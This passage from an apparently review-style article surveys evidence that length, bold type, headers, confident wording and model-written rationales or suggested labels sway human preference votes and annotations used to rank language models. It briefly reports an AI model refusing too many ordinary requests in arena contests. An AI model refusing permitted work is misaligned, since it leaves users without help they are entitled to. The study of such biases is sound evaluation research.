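The estimated effect of each formatting feature shrinks when the other features are included in the analysis, and the estimates for headers and lists fall by about 60%. After correction for the number of tests, none of the ten pairs of features showed a reliable interaction, such as bold type mattering more in an answer with headers.

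Adding the features barely improved the prediction of individual votes. The regression picked the winner of 63.5% of votes with formatting alone, 63.7% with length added and 64.2% with language features added as well. The researchers measured this on the same votes they had used to fit the regression. Presentation can still change a model's rank, because a model presents its answers in similar ways across thousands of contests and many models have nearly equal scores.

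### Where bold type goes with more wins

Bold type had a much weaker association with winning in longer conversations than in single-question ones, which accounted for about 89% of the votes. In the regression with all thirteen features, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in single-question conversations and 3.1% in longer ones. For headers, the increase in odds fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The changes for length (10.9% to 7.7%) and MATTR (16.2% to 13.7%) were too small to distinguish from chance.

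Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headers help a voter find the main points when the voter has little else to judge by. After several turns, the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and handles corrections, so layout may matter less. They cite research on learning materials, where highlighting key points improves retention, but that research doesn't involve choosing between two answers.

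Voters also sorted themselves into these groups by choosing whether to continue a conversation. Those who continued may have had harder questions or cared more about the answer, and they may have continued because of what the first answers were like. The way the researchers counted bold type may also contribute. They added up each response's formatting over all the turns, and a gap of ten bold phrases is more conspicuous in one answer than across five. The counting method can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for lists, counted the same way, hardly changed.

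Bold type was associated with higher odds of winning in all fourteen subject areas that had enough votes, from 15.0% higher in education to 63.7% higher in politics and government, although the smaller subjects have wide margins of error. The associations varied more by type of task. The researchers sorted the opening questions by task using keyword rules they had not validated, and about a third of the questions fell into a category called "other". In the formatting-only regression, bold was associated with 38.9% higher odds for advice and 34.7% higher odds for summaries, but 11.8% lower odds for translations, where the margin of error includes zero. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds when users asked for code and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks, so their near-zero average combines opposite associations.

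Length was also more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among long ones. Among answers below the median length of 691 tokens, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Extra text may give voters information that a short answer lacks, but add little to an answer that is already long.

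### Adjusted rankings and capability benchmarks

Controlling for formatting alone left the French ranking similar overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between raw and adjusted scores. But Mistral Large 2512 fell from third to twenty-fourth, and GPT-5.3 rose from forty-fifth to twenty-seventh. Controlling for all thirteen features lowered the correlation to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. GPT-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3 gained 43.

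Compar:IA's public leaderboard shows similar jumps. On 27 July 2026, switching on its control for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. These moves don't show that the adjustment worked, although many people would find the new order more believable because other evaluations have led them to expect GPT-5.3 to be the stronger model. The adjusted list also kept Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, in fourth place and moved the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th.

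Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If formatting misleads voters about capability, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to the benchmark results, but it did not. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation across 38 matching models was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting controlled and 0.635 with all thirteen features controlled. The formatting-controlled ranking had a lower correlation than the raw one on all seven benchmarks, but the margin of error for every difference included zero.

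The comparison is too small to show that adjustment makes the ranking worse. Each of the seven benchmarks shared between 10 and 38 models with the arena, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 was among the models matched to the Epoch index. The formatting-controlled French ranking agreed slightly better than the raw one with Arena's rankings, which also come from votes, but again the differences were within the margin of error.

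Subtracting the association with formatting may also bring no improvement. Models that use more formatting had higher raw scores, with a correlation of 0.60. If capable models also format their answers more, the subtraction removes some of the evidence of their capability. Whether an arena should make this adjustment anyway depends on what the ranking is meant to measure, which a later section discusses.

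### Length against markdown

LMSYS found that votes were much more strongly associated with length than with any markdown feature, while in the thirteen-feature French regression, bold (11.0%) ranks above length (8.3%). The difference comes largely from which features are analyzed together. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features, length had the largest coefficient. It shrank substantially only after they added the language features, which overlap with length. One of these, the ratio of different words to total words, falls automatically as a response grows, so it accounts for part of the association with length. This overlap also makes the ratio's own estimate of −26.3% hard to interpret.

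Alibaba's Qwen team also found evidence that length matters. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote replies up or down. They tested how well the models predicted other people's preferences, including Chatbot Arena votes. For each pair, they combined the gap between the reward model's two scores with LMSYS's style features. Controlling for length improved the predictions more than controlling for markdown, and controlling for both improved them most.

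This test captures only part of the effect of length on voters. The reward model's score already reflects any preference for length the model has learned, so the style features can pick up only what the score misses. *WorldPM* also reports a result without this limitation, which is that in the StackExchange votes themselves, winning correlated more strongly with a reply's length than with its number of markdown markers. People wrote those replies, so the association is not confined to chatbot text. The researchers suggest that longer replies usually reflect more effort and may therefore be better.

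Controlling for style greatly changed predictions of Chatbot Arena votes but barely changed predictions of HelpSteer2 ratings, which paid annotators gave under detailed guidelines. The researchers attribute the small change for HelpSteer2 to the dataset's strict quality control. If they are right, the association between style and choice depends on how people do the comparison. Koo and colleagues' paid workers picked longer and shorter answers about equally often, which fits that explanation.

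People who ask for code may want less text around it. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied about 500 choices from each of three sources: Copilot Arena completions, Chatbot Arena conversations about code, and edits that programmers requested in an editor. From the Copilot Arena data, they kept only votes for the second suggestion, because users may accept the first without reading the other.

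The researchers listed qualities for each setting, such as error handling or conciseness, drawing partly on a language model and partly on engineers' comments. A language model then marked which response in each pair had more of each quality. They fitted one regression to the developers' choices and one to the choices of each of 13 automated judges, then compared the weights.

In conversations about code, the judges gave more weight than developers to detailed explanations, by 0.355 in log-odds for GPT-5 and 0.303 for GPT-4o. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and developers preferring shorter ones. The gaps alone show only that developers valued detailed explanations less than the judges did, and the quality measured combines length with clarity and detail. A language model also did the marking, so the result depends on what it treated as a detailed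 explanation. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that all voters reward length equally.

### What the votes cannot separate

Length, lists and bold type tend to occur together, so the size of each one's coefficient depends on which of the others are in the regression. More votes would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't remove this correlation. An analyst can estimate with some confidence how much a long, heavily formatted answer gains over a short, plain one, but it is much harder to tell how much of that gain comes from the bold type.

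Each model also has its own formatting habits. Suppose model X always uses ten bold phrases, model Y never uses any, and X wins 60% of their contests. That win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, which could come entirely from better answers, entirely from the bold type, or from any mixture. The regression can separate the two effects only by using pairs in which the gap in bold type differs from the usual one, and the two models' results against other models. If X does sometimes omit bold type, but mainly when a question needs a one-line answer, the pairs without it also contain a different kind of question.

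In the French data, much of the association between style and votes reflects the habits of particular models. Bold went with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression left out model scores, and 11.0% higher odds when it included them. For average sentence length, the estimate fell from 23.7% to 2.3%. Models that write longer sentences win more often, but sentence length has little association with winning once the model is accounted for.

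Style control then uses these smaller coefficients to adjust for the full difference between models. It assumes that a model's permanent habit affects voters as much as an occasional difference in length or formatting does. This assumption can't be tested with the votes. Voters might stop noticing bold type that appears in every answer, or occasional bold type might serve a purpose that habitual bold type doesn't.

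Finally, a longer answer may also be more complete. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that sets out its steps is both longer and better. Imagine 100 pairs in which voters don't care about length. In 60 of them, the longer answer is also more complete and wins 70% of the time. In the other 40, the answers are equally complete and each wins half the time. The longer answer wins 62% of the contests overall, and a regression with no measure of completeness would give length a positive coefficient. The adjustment would then lower a model's score for being thorough.

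Refusals can also make it hard to separate the effect of style from that of content. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the contests that had made GPT-4o-mini's high rank controversial, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused somewhat too many requests. A refusal is usually short and plain, so when voters reject one, the regression records a win for the longer, more formatted answer. Style control could therefore remove some of the credit GPT-4o-mini earned by answering.

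Analysts could add a marker for refusals, such as the refusal-related words that LMSYS mentions as a possible feature. Completeness and correctness are much harder to measure. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both conclude that the next step is an experiment that deliberately changes how a response is presented.

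## Experiments that change a response's length, tone or layout on purpose

Vote data alone can't separate the effect of a response's form from that of its content, but an experiment can. Researchers write a second version that makes the same claims in a different form, then randomly assign which version each person sees, so the two groups of people differ only by chance. If one version wins more often, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the difference in form caused it.

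### What a clean test needs

In a clean test of formatting, half of the annotators would compare response B with response A in plain text, and the other half would compare B with the same response A with bold type and headings. A and B would appear in random positions, and someone other than the annotators would check that the two versions of A make the same claims. Showing the two versions of A side by side would be simpler, but annotators would have only the formatting to judge and might react to a difference they would normally overlook.

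The test would also need a version of A with a factual error, or something similar, so that researchers could compare the effect of the layout with the effect of a real difference in quality. A separate group would judge accuracy, because asking people about errors can change how they rate the whole answer.

Small effects take many votes to detect. Suppose bold type raises a response's win rate from 50% to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,600 votes on each version, with and without bold. A rise from 50% to 67% needs only about 130 per version.

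The hardest requirement is keeping the content the same. Deleting asterisks leaves every word in place, but halving an answer usually removes information. In the original pairs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgements with rubric scores, the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time, and people picked the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers then regenerated weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 returning annotators judged 300 of the new pairs. They acknowledge that even this reversal doesn't isolate length, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and regenerating it may change its quality in other ways.

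### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

In the best-known experiment on length, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 everyday questions. They asked for six kinds of answer, each in versions of about 100 and 50 words: correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor errors, with several major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit the description.

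The study used 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who together compared every pair of answer types on every question, in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. Workers could declare a tie and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. A second group of 20 "experts" judged 200 of the same comparisons. They were called experts because of their command of English, not their knowledge of the questions' subjects, and had to hold a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

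Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into ratings on the Elo scale that arenas use. The table shows how many points each change lowered the rating compared with the correct 100-word answer.

| Change to the correct 100-word answer | Points lost with crowd workers | Points lost with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 words | 121 | 133 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
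| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Bad grammar | 76 | 54 |

A loss of 121 points means that the longer correct answer would be expected to win 67% of contests with the shorter one, counting a tie as half a win. Several major errors lowered an answer's crowd rating by only 66 points, so the error-free version would be expected to win 59%. Halving the length therefore lowered the rating nearly twice as much as adding several major errors. The crowd's ratings even favoured a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one, with an expected win rate of 58%.

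The experts' ratings reverse that result, with the short correct answer 137 points ahead of the long one with major errors, which corresponds to a 69% win rate. But the experts also preferred longer answers. In both groups, the 100-word version was rated higher than the 50-word version for all six kinds of answer, by an average of 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the experts. These ratings don't support Wu and Aji's description of the experts as the judges least biased towards length, which they based on how the experts' choices were distributed.

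The expert figures are much less certain. Each type of answer appeared in 880 crowd comparisons but only about 33 expert ones, so the margin of error on any gap between expert scores is well over 100 points. The 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to be explained by chance, but the true penalty for a minor error, measured at 25 points, could easily be zero. On the comparisons they shared, the two groups agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08.

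Position effects should largely cancel out, because every pair appeared in both orders. The paper's introduction describes the crowd as almost unbiased by position, but its analysis reports a notable preference for the first answer. The experts tended to prefer the second.

The design's weak point is that the short answers were new answers with less room for advice. A reader who prefers a 100-word answer on coping with stress to a 50-word one may simply want more ideas. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of length and detail, and can't show the effect of adding words without adding content.

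### Overall choice and judged accuracy

People can reasonably prefer a longer answer, but a correct answer shouldn't seem less accurate because it is short. Wu and Aji tested this by asking judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd rated the short answer 93 points below the long one, although neither contained an error. The experts put the same two answers 140 points apart.

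The crowd also struggled to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy rating was 955 for short answers with several major errors and 963 for short correct ones. The workers might not have known the facts or checked them, and the task gave them little reason to check.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found more direct signs that a general impression influences judgements about facts. They showed crowd workers answers that a model had written for a different question. These answers were obviously irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The workers still marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

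Checking answers for errors can also influence the overall scores people give. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had first checked each answer for a list of errors and from people who had not. Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the overall scores of the first group. An annotation form that asks about accuracy before preference may therefore produce different preference labels from one that asks only for preference.

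Among people who gave only an overall score, a refusal lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, even though other workers had flagged those errors.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues then varied how answers sounded by giving five models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. They compared the results with answers written without such an instruction. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The experiment covered 1,500 answers, and separate groups of crowd workers rated overall quality, marked errors and judged tone. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true number of errors.

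| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found nearly twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. The crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive answers. Simple or complex language made little difference to the errors they reported.

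The researchers' figures are rough. If their 300 answers were spread evenly over the five conditions, 24.6% is about 15 of 60 answers and 12.5% is 7 or 8. The difference between assertive and cautious answers could shrink a lot in a larger sample. The gap between the crowd's figures and the researchers' is much more reliable, because it is large in every row.

Assertive and complex answers received slightly higher overall scores, and cautious answers received the lowest. Tone alone can't explain this, because the hidden instructions also changed the content. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model said it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead, so a low rating would reflect the missing recipe. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of error rates, but the remaining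 cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims.

A later experiment came closer to changing tone alone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed only the words in an explanation that express certainty, using "might" in the hedged version, for example, and "definitely" in the confident one. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one moral scenario with an image, a model's verdict on it and an explanation. The researchers deliberately gave some explanations a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

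Confident wording made workers less critical of an explanation's reasoning but no more likely to accept its conclusion. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict (3.70, 3.85 and 3.78 on a seven-point scale) and their trust in the system hardly changed.

These percentages appear to pool flawed and sound explanations, because workers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones, a higher rate than for any of the three tones. Part of the drop could therefore come from workers reporting fewer errors in sound explanations, though tone had its largest effect on explanations with a missing step. A contradiction lowered agreement from 4.21 to 3.52 and raised the share of workers reporting an error from 15.5% to 69.0%, about five times the 10-point difference between hedged and confident wording.

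Two experiments with different materials and different ways of changing the tone found that people report fewer errors in confident text, the best-replicated effect among these studies. The evidence that people also prefer confident text overall is weaker, because it rests on a slight advantage in Hosking and colleagues' scores, and Park and colleagues found no matching change in agreement. Neither experiment asked people to choose between a hedged and a confident response.

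Rewording a text can also change how readers rate it, even when nobody intends to change its claims. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts written by people with versions rewritten by a language model. They tended to favour the rewrites for clarity and excitement, with a moderate effect, but they preferred the original for a substantial share of texts and had no clear preference for many others. The readers found most of the questions subjective and difficult, which would add noise to any such comparison.

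### Longer explanations for the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided the main weakness of Wu and Aji's experiment by keeping the answer fixed. They showed people a question and a model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Each answer had a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The wording also presented the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The 179 participants judged 40 questions each and saw each question in one of the nine versions.

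People gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was more than 100. Stated certainty also had a strong effect at every step from "not sure" to "sure".

The extra text didn't help people recognise wrong answers. If one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one had the higher estimate 57% of the time without an explanation and 54% of the time with a long one, where guessing would give 50%. The difference could be due to chance. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so a longer argument only made them more confident.

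Certainty words can help people judge an answer if they reflect how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues separately analysed the cases in which the wording roughly matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" attached to an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In those cases, people distinguished correct from wrong answers better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations.

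People in this experiment judged one answer at a time, so it shows an effect on belief but doesn't test the effect on choice. A reader who finds two responses equally believable may still pick the shorter one.

### One correct answer in three forms

Suppose someone asks how to deal with stress, and a model gives a correct answer of about 50 words that recommends exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep and time to relax. An experiment could present this answer as a plain paragraph, as a bulleted list with the same advice, or as a 100-word version that restates each point without adding any advice.

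**The padded answer.** Wu and Aji's crowd ratings would give the 100-word version a 67% chance of being preferred to the paragraph, but their longer answers could include more advice, so padding alone probably gains less. Several findings suggest it might gain nothing. Koo and colleagues' paid workers chose longer and shorter answers about equally often. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem, and padding makes this answer repetitive. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, slightly favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. These last two results are associations, because neither group changed the length on purpose.

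Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that readers would think the padded answer more likely to be correct, whichever answer they choose. This assumes that restated advice works like a longer explanation, and none of these studies tested padding that adds no argument.

Wu and Aji, Hosking and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Steyvers and colleagues didn't vary layout, so their results can't be used to predict the effect of a bulleted list. The votes suggest that a list improves a response's chance of winning only slightly, if at all, since lists had little association with winning in regressions by LMSYS and by Zilinskas and colleagues that included the other features. Confirming an effect that small would take tens of thousands of votes.

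*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) tested human and model judges on answers with richer layout, and on answers with false authority or factual errors. A result for richer layout wouldn't show the effect of bullets alone. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people recruited online evaluated answers that the researchers had altered in structure, jargon, length or flattery. The researchers told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their evaluations in detail. Arena voters get no such instructions, so they might react differently to the same answers.

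Under Wu and Aji's ratings, a 100-word answer with one minor error, such as an invented name, has an expected win rate of about 65% against a correct 50-word answer, among both crowd workers and experts. With several major errors, its expected win rate is 58% among crowd workers but 31% among experts. The expert figures rest on few comparisons, and none of these studies repeated the test with answers from newer models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot than those tested, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee.

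## Rationales and suggested answers shown beside the responses

An annotation form can also show text that belongs to neither response. In Koo and colleagues' study, a one-sentence false claim about majority opinion swayed workers more than answer position did. Some developers add much longer texts, such as the analysis of the user's intent that annotators read in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*. Additions like these can help people who lack the time or knowledge to check a response unaided, but they can also push people towards a particular choice.

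The added text may be

- a supporting argument, which gives reasons to think a response is good
- an opposing argument, which gives reasons to think it is bad
- a pair of arguments, one on each side
- a suggested label, which names a choice without giving a reason
- a critique, which points to a particular error that the annotator can check.

### Arguments for and against an answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on supporting and opposing arguments. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half from Social IQA (SIQA), which tests reasoning about social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA (CQA), which tests general common sense. The researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, making 200 question–answer pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one rationale for why each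 answer was plausible and one for why it was not.

One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's supporting rationale described a bedroom as a private space with few disturbances, while its opposing rationale called it communal because many people share theirs. Neither rationale contained evidence about the person in the question, but both drew attention to circumstances that would matter if true.

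Raters recruited online saw a question with a single answer and judged how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Beside it, they saw a rationale supporting the answer, one opposing it, or both. Five people rated each question-answer pair in each of these three conditions, for 3,000 ratings. Another 1,000 ratings, made without a rationale, came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

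The table gives the mean ratings, with the change from the no-rationale rating in brackets. The first row is calculated from those changes.

| Rationale shown | SIQA, correct answer | SIQA, wrong answer | CQA, correct answer | CQA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Supporting | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) |
| Opposing | 2.72 (−1.39) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) |
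| Both | 3.36 (−0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

Opposing rationales had the largest effect. They lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than one point on both tests, which is more than the distance between "likely" and "plausible". The ratings of wrong answers fell by about half a point, partly because they were already closer to the bottom of the scale.

Supporting rationales raised people's ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered their ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues explain the drop with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation give as much information as is needed and no more. If someone writes a paragraph to defend an obvious answer as "plausible", a reader may conclude that it is at most plausible and lower a rating that started at "likely" or above. When language models rated the same pairs, supporting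 rationales instead raised their ratings of correct answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points.

The ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study, so stricter raters in the new study could explain some of the drop in ratings of correct answers. But stricter raters would also have rated wrong answers lower, and those ratings rose. The gap between supporting and opposing rationales doesn't depend on the earlier ratings. Correct answers scored 1.12 points higher with a supporting rationale than with an opposing one on SIQA and 0.63 points higher on CQA. For wrong answers, the gaps were 0.96 and 0.90. The overall shift in ratings was significant in every condition except supporting rationales on SIQA (p = 0.069).

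The length of a rationale was almost unrelated to how far the ratings moved, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. GPT-4o wrote all the rationales from the same two prompts, so their lengths may have varied too little to show such an effect.

### A display that argues for one response

These ratings allow a rough estimate of the effect of showing a supporting rationale beside the wrong answer and an opposing rationale beside the correct one. On SIQA, the wrong answer would average 2.81 and the correct one 2.72, erasing the correct answer's lead of about 1.8 points. On CQA, the correct answer would stay ahead, 3.28 to 2.86, but its lead would shrink from 1.94 points to 0.42.

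The same subtraction works for other displays. The table shows the correct answer's lead in each.

| Rationale beside the correct answer | Rationale beside the wrong answer | Lead on SIQA | Lead on CQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Supporting | Opposing | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| Both | Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Supporting | Supporting | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| None | Supporting | 1.30 | 1.49 |
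| Opposing | None | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Opposing | Supporting | −0.09 | 0.42 |

Rationales that favoured the wrong answer reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.86 points on SIQA and 1.52 on CQA, while rationales that favoured the correct answer increased it by only 0.22 and 0.01. Correct answers were already rated near the top of the scale without rationales, and supporting rationales lowered their ratings.

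Displays that treat the two answers alike would also shrink the better answer's lead. When a supporting and an opposing argument appear beside each answer, the lead falls by 45% on SIQA and by 25% on CQA. The opposing argument usually outweighs the supporting one, which hurts the better answer more. In a pairwise comparison, a smaller lead would make labels noisier because more annotators would pick the worse response.

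All of these leads are inferences about choices that nobody observed, because Palta and colleagues' raters judged answers one at a time. An annotator who sees both answers together might find the better one obvious regardless of the rationales, or might notice that GPT-4o's rationales are favorable to one answer and critical of the other. Mean ratings also don't translate directly into win rates. A lead of −0.09 could come from pairs that are all nearly even, or from pairs in which the correct answer clearly wins about half the time and clearly loses the rest.

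It is also unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller outside common-sense questions. Palta and colleagues worry that it would be larger in technical subjects, since people were swayed even on everyday matters, where they count as experts. They also note that facts may constrain arguments more tightly in science or law. Both can be true of the same subject, because facts limit a persuasive argument only if the annotator knows them or can look them up.

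### Written comparisons beside a pair

Few researchers have measured how showing a rationale beside a pair of responses changes people's choices, although some annotation forms would allow such a test. The form in *PRD* (2023), a paper on language models that judge and discuss one another's answers, has a button that shows or hides automated comparisons of the two answers, so an annotator can read a model's opinion of the pair before choosing.

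One direct test comes from Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning*. They had a language model fill in a table for each pair of texts. Each row covered one aspect, such as clarity, and the columns listed what was true only of the left text, only of the right text and of both. Models often contradict themselves in such comparisons, for instance by describing a quality as common to both texts and then counting it as a strength of one. To reduce these contradictions, the researchers generated eight tables and had a model pick the most consistent one in a knockout tournament. A version that needed less computation used a single table.

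Annotators first chose the left text, the right text or a tie. They then saw the table, decided whether to change their choice and gave a reason if they did. Three annotators judged each pair, and 96 pairs of chatbot responses and 98 pairs of Reddit post summaries were usable. Yan and colleagues counted a choice as right if it matched the label in the original dataset. The selected tables tended to move annotators from wrong choices to right ones, but the single tables could mislead them.

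A written comparison can change a preference label in either direction, depending on its quality. The experiment can't show how much the tables themselves improved people's choices, because no group reconsidered its choices without a table, and a second look might help by itself. The experiment could also understate the tables' influence, because people saw them after choosing and may have defended their choices. Annotators who read a comparison before choosing have no earlier choice to defend.

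A table selected for consistency can still contain false claims. Some annotators complained of invented claims, more often in the single tables but also in the selected ones. When GPT-4 used the selected tables to predict which text people preferred, it matched the original label for 66.6% of the chatbot pairs and 73.8% of the summary pairs. If we take those labels as correct, an annotator who always followed the tables would probably also be wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

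### Suggested labels without reasons

People readily adopt suggested labels, even though a label alone gives them no reasoning to evaluate. The evidence comes from tasks in which people sort passages of text into themes. These tasks resemble preference comparisons in that several answers can be defensible.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators marked which of 20 themes applied to each quote, such as advice from family and friends or a wish to avoid the virus. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

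One group worked without help. A second saw GPT-4's suggested themes listed below the quote, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested themes already highlighted on the form. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested. With suggestions, the share was 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The note about AI therefore did little to make people more sceptical.

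Suggestions also made annotators agree more often. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without help and 38% when the form highlighted those themes in advance. A shared suggestion can therefore raise agreement while moving the labels towards one model's choices.

On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra themes, the same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed how often annotators found particular themes: unaided majorities found "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while majorities who saw the suggestions as a list found it in 19.

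Annotators who saw suggestions did not work faster, and some took longer, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They passed simple comprehension checks as often as the unaided group and felt more confident, so they probably had not stopped reading. They may have read each quote with the suggested theme in mind and decided the theme fit well enough.

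Experts also followed suggestions in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024). Four policy specialists assigned up to 20 topics to each paragraph of interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each specialist worked on one transcript with GPT-4's suggested topics and on another without them. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. They also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, though these speeds exclude one specialist whose work was interrupted.

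Agreement rose from 36.6% to 84.4% on one transcript but only from 59.6% to 68.9% on another. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference, but their calculation treats every paragraph as independent evidence. The study had only four people and four transcripts, so the evidence that agreement rose is convincing, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

The specialists might have followed GPT-4 because it was right. Only one specialist annotated each transcript without suggestions, so the study can't show whether two unaided specialists would have agreed more with each other than with the model. An earlier stage of the study gives some reason to doubt that they followed GPT-4 because it was right. Two specialists drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them, and two did so without it. Those who saw the list mostly merged or deleted its entries, while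 the others wrote topics closely tailored to their transcripts. After discussing both lists, all four agreed on 20 topics, including 5 that GPT-4 had missed. One of these was policing and surveillance, which they defended firmly although it took up only a small part of the interviews.

A suggested choice would add less in a preference comparison than in a list of 20 themes, because an annotator choosing between two or three responses has usually considered them all, whereas someone scanning 20 themes may never have thought of the one the model suggests. The increases in these two studies therefore can't be carried over to pairwise choices. But the suggestions did work on judgements where reasonable people differ, as they do over two responses of similar quality, and neither study tested easy, factual judgements.

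### Critiques that point to an error

The case for showing annotators model-written text is strongest for critiques. People can't reward a correct answer if they can't recognise it, and checking a claim that a certain line of code is faulty is usually easier than searching the whole program for faults. Without help, an annotator may prefer a long, confident response that is wrong. A critique that names the mistake can prevent this, so withholding critiques can also lead to bad labels.

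Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. For example, a model was asked to describe the setting of a story about a king and placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story takes place in a video game, which a reader can confirm in seconds because the story mentions Minecraft.

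People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The most important test used summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading, each with a known flaw. Readers with critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often, which is hard to explain as mere persuasion because the flaws really existed.

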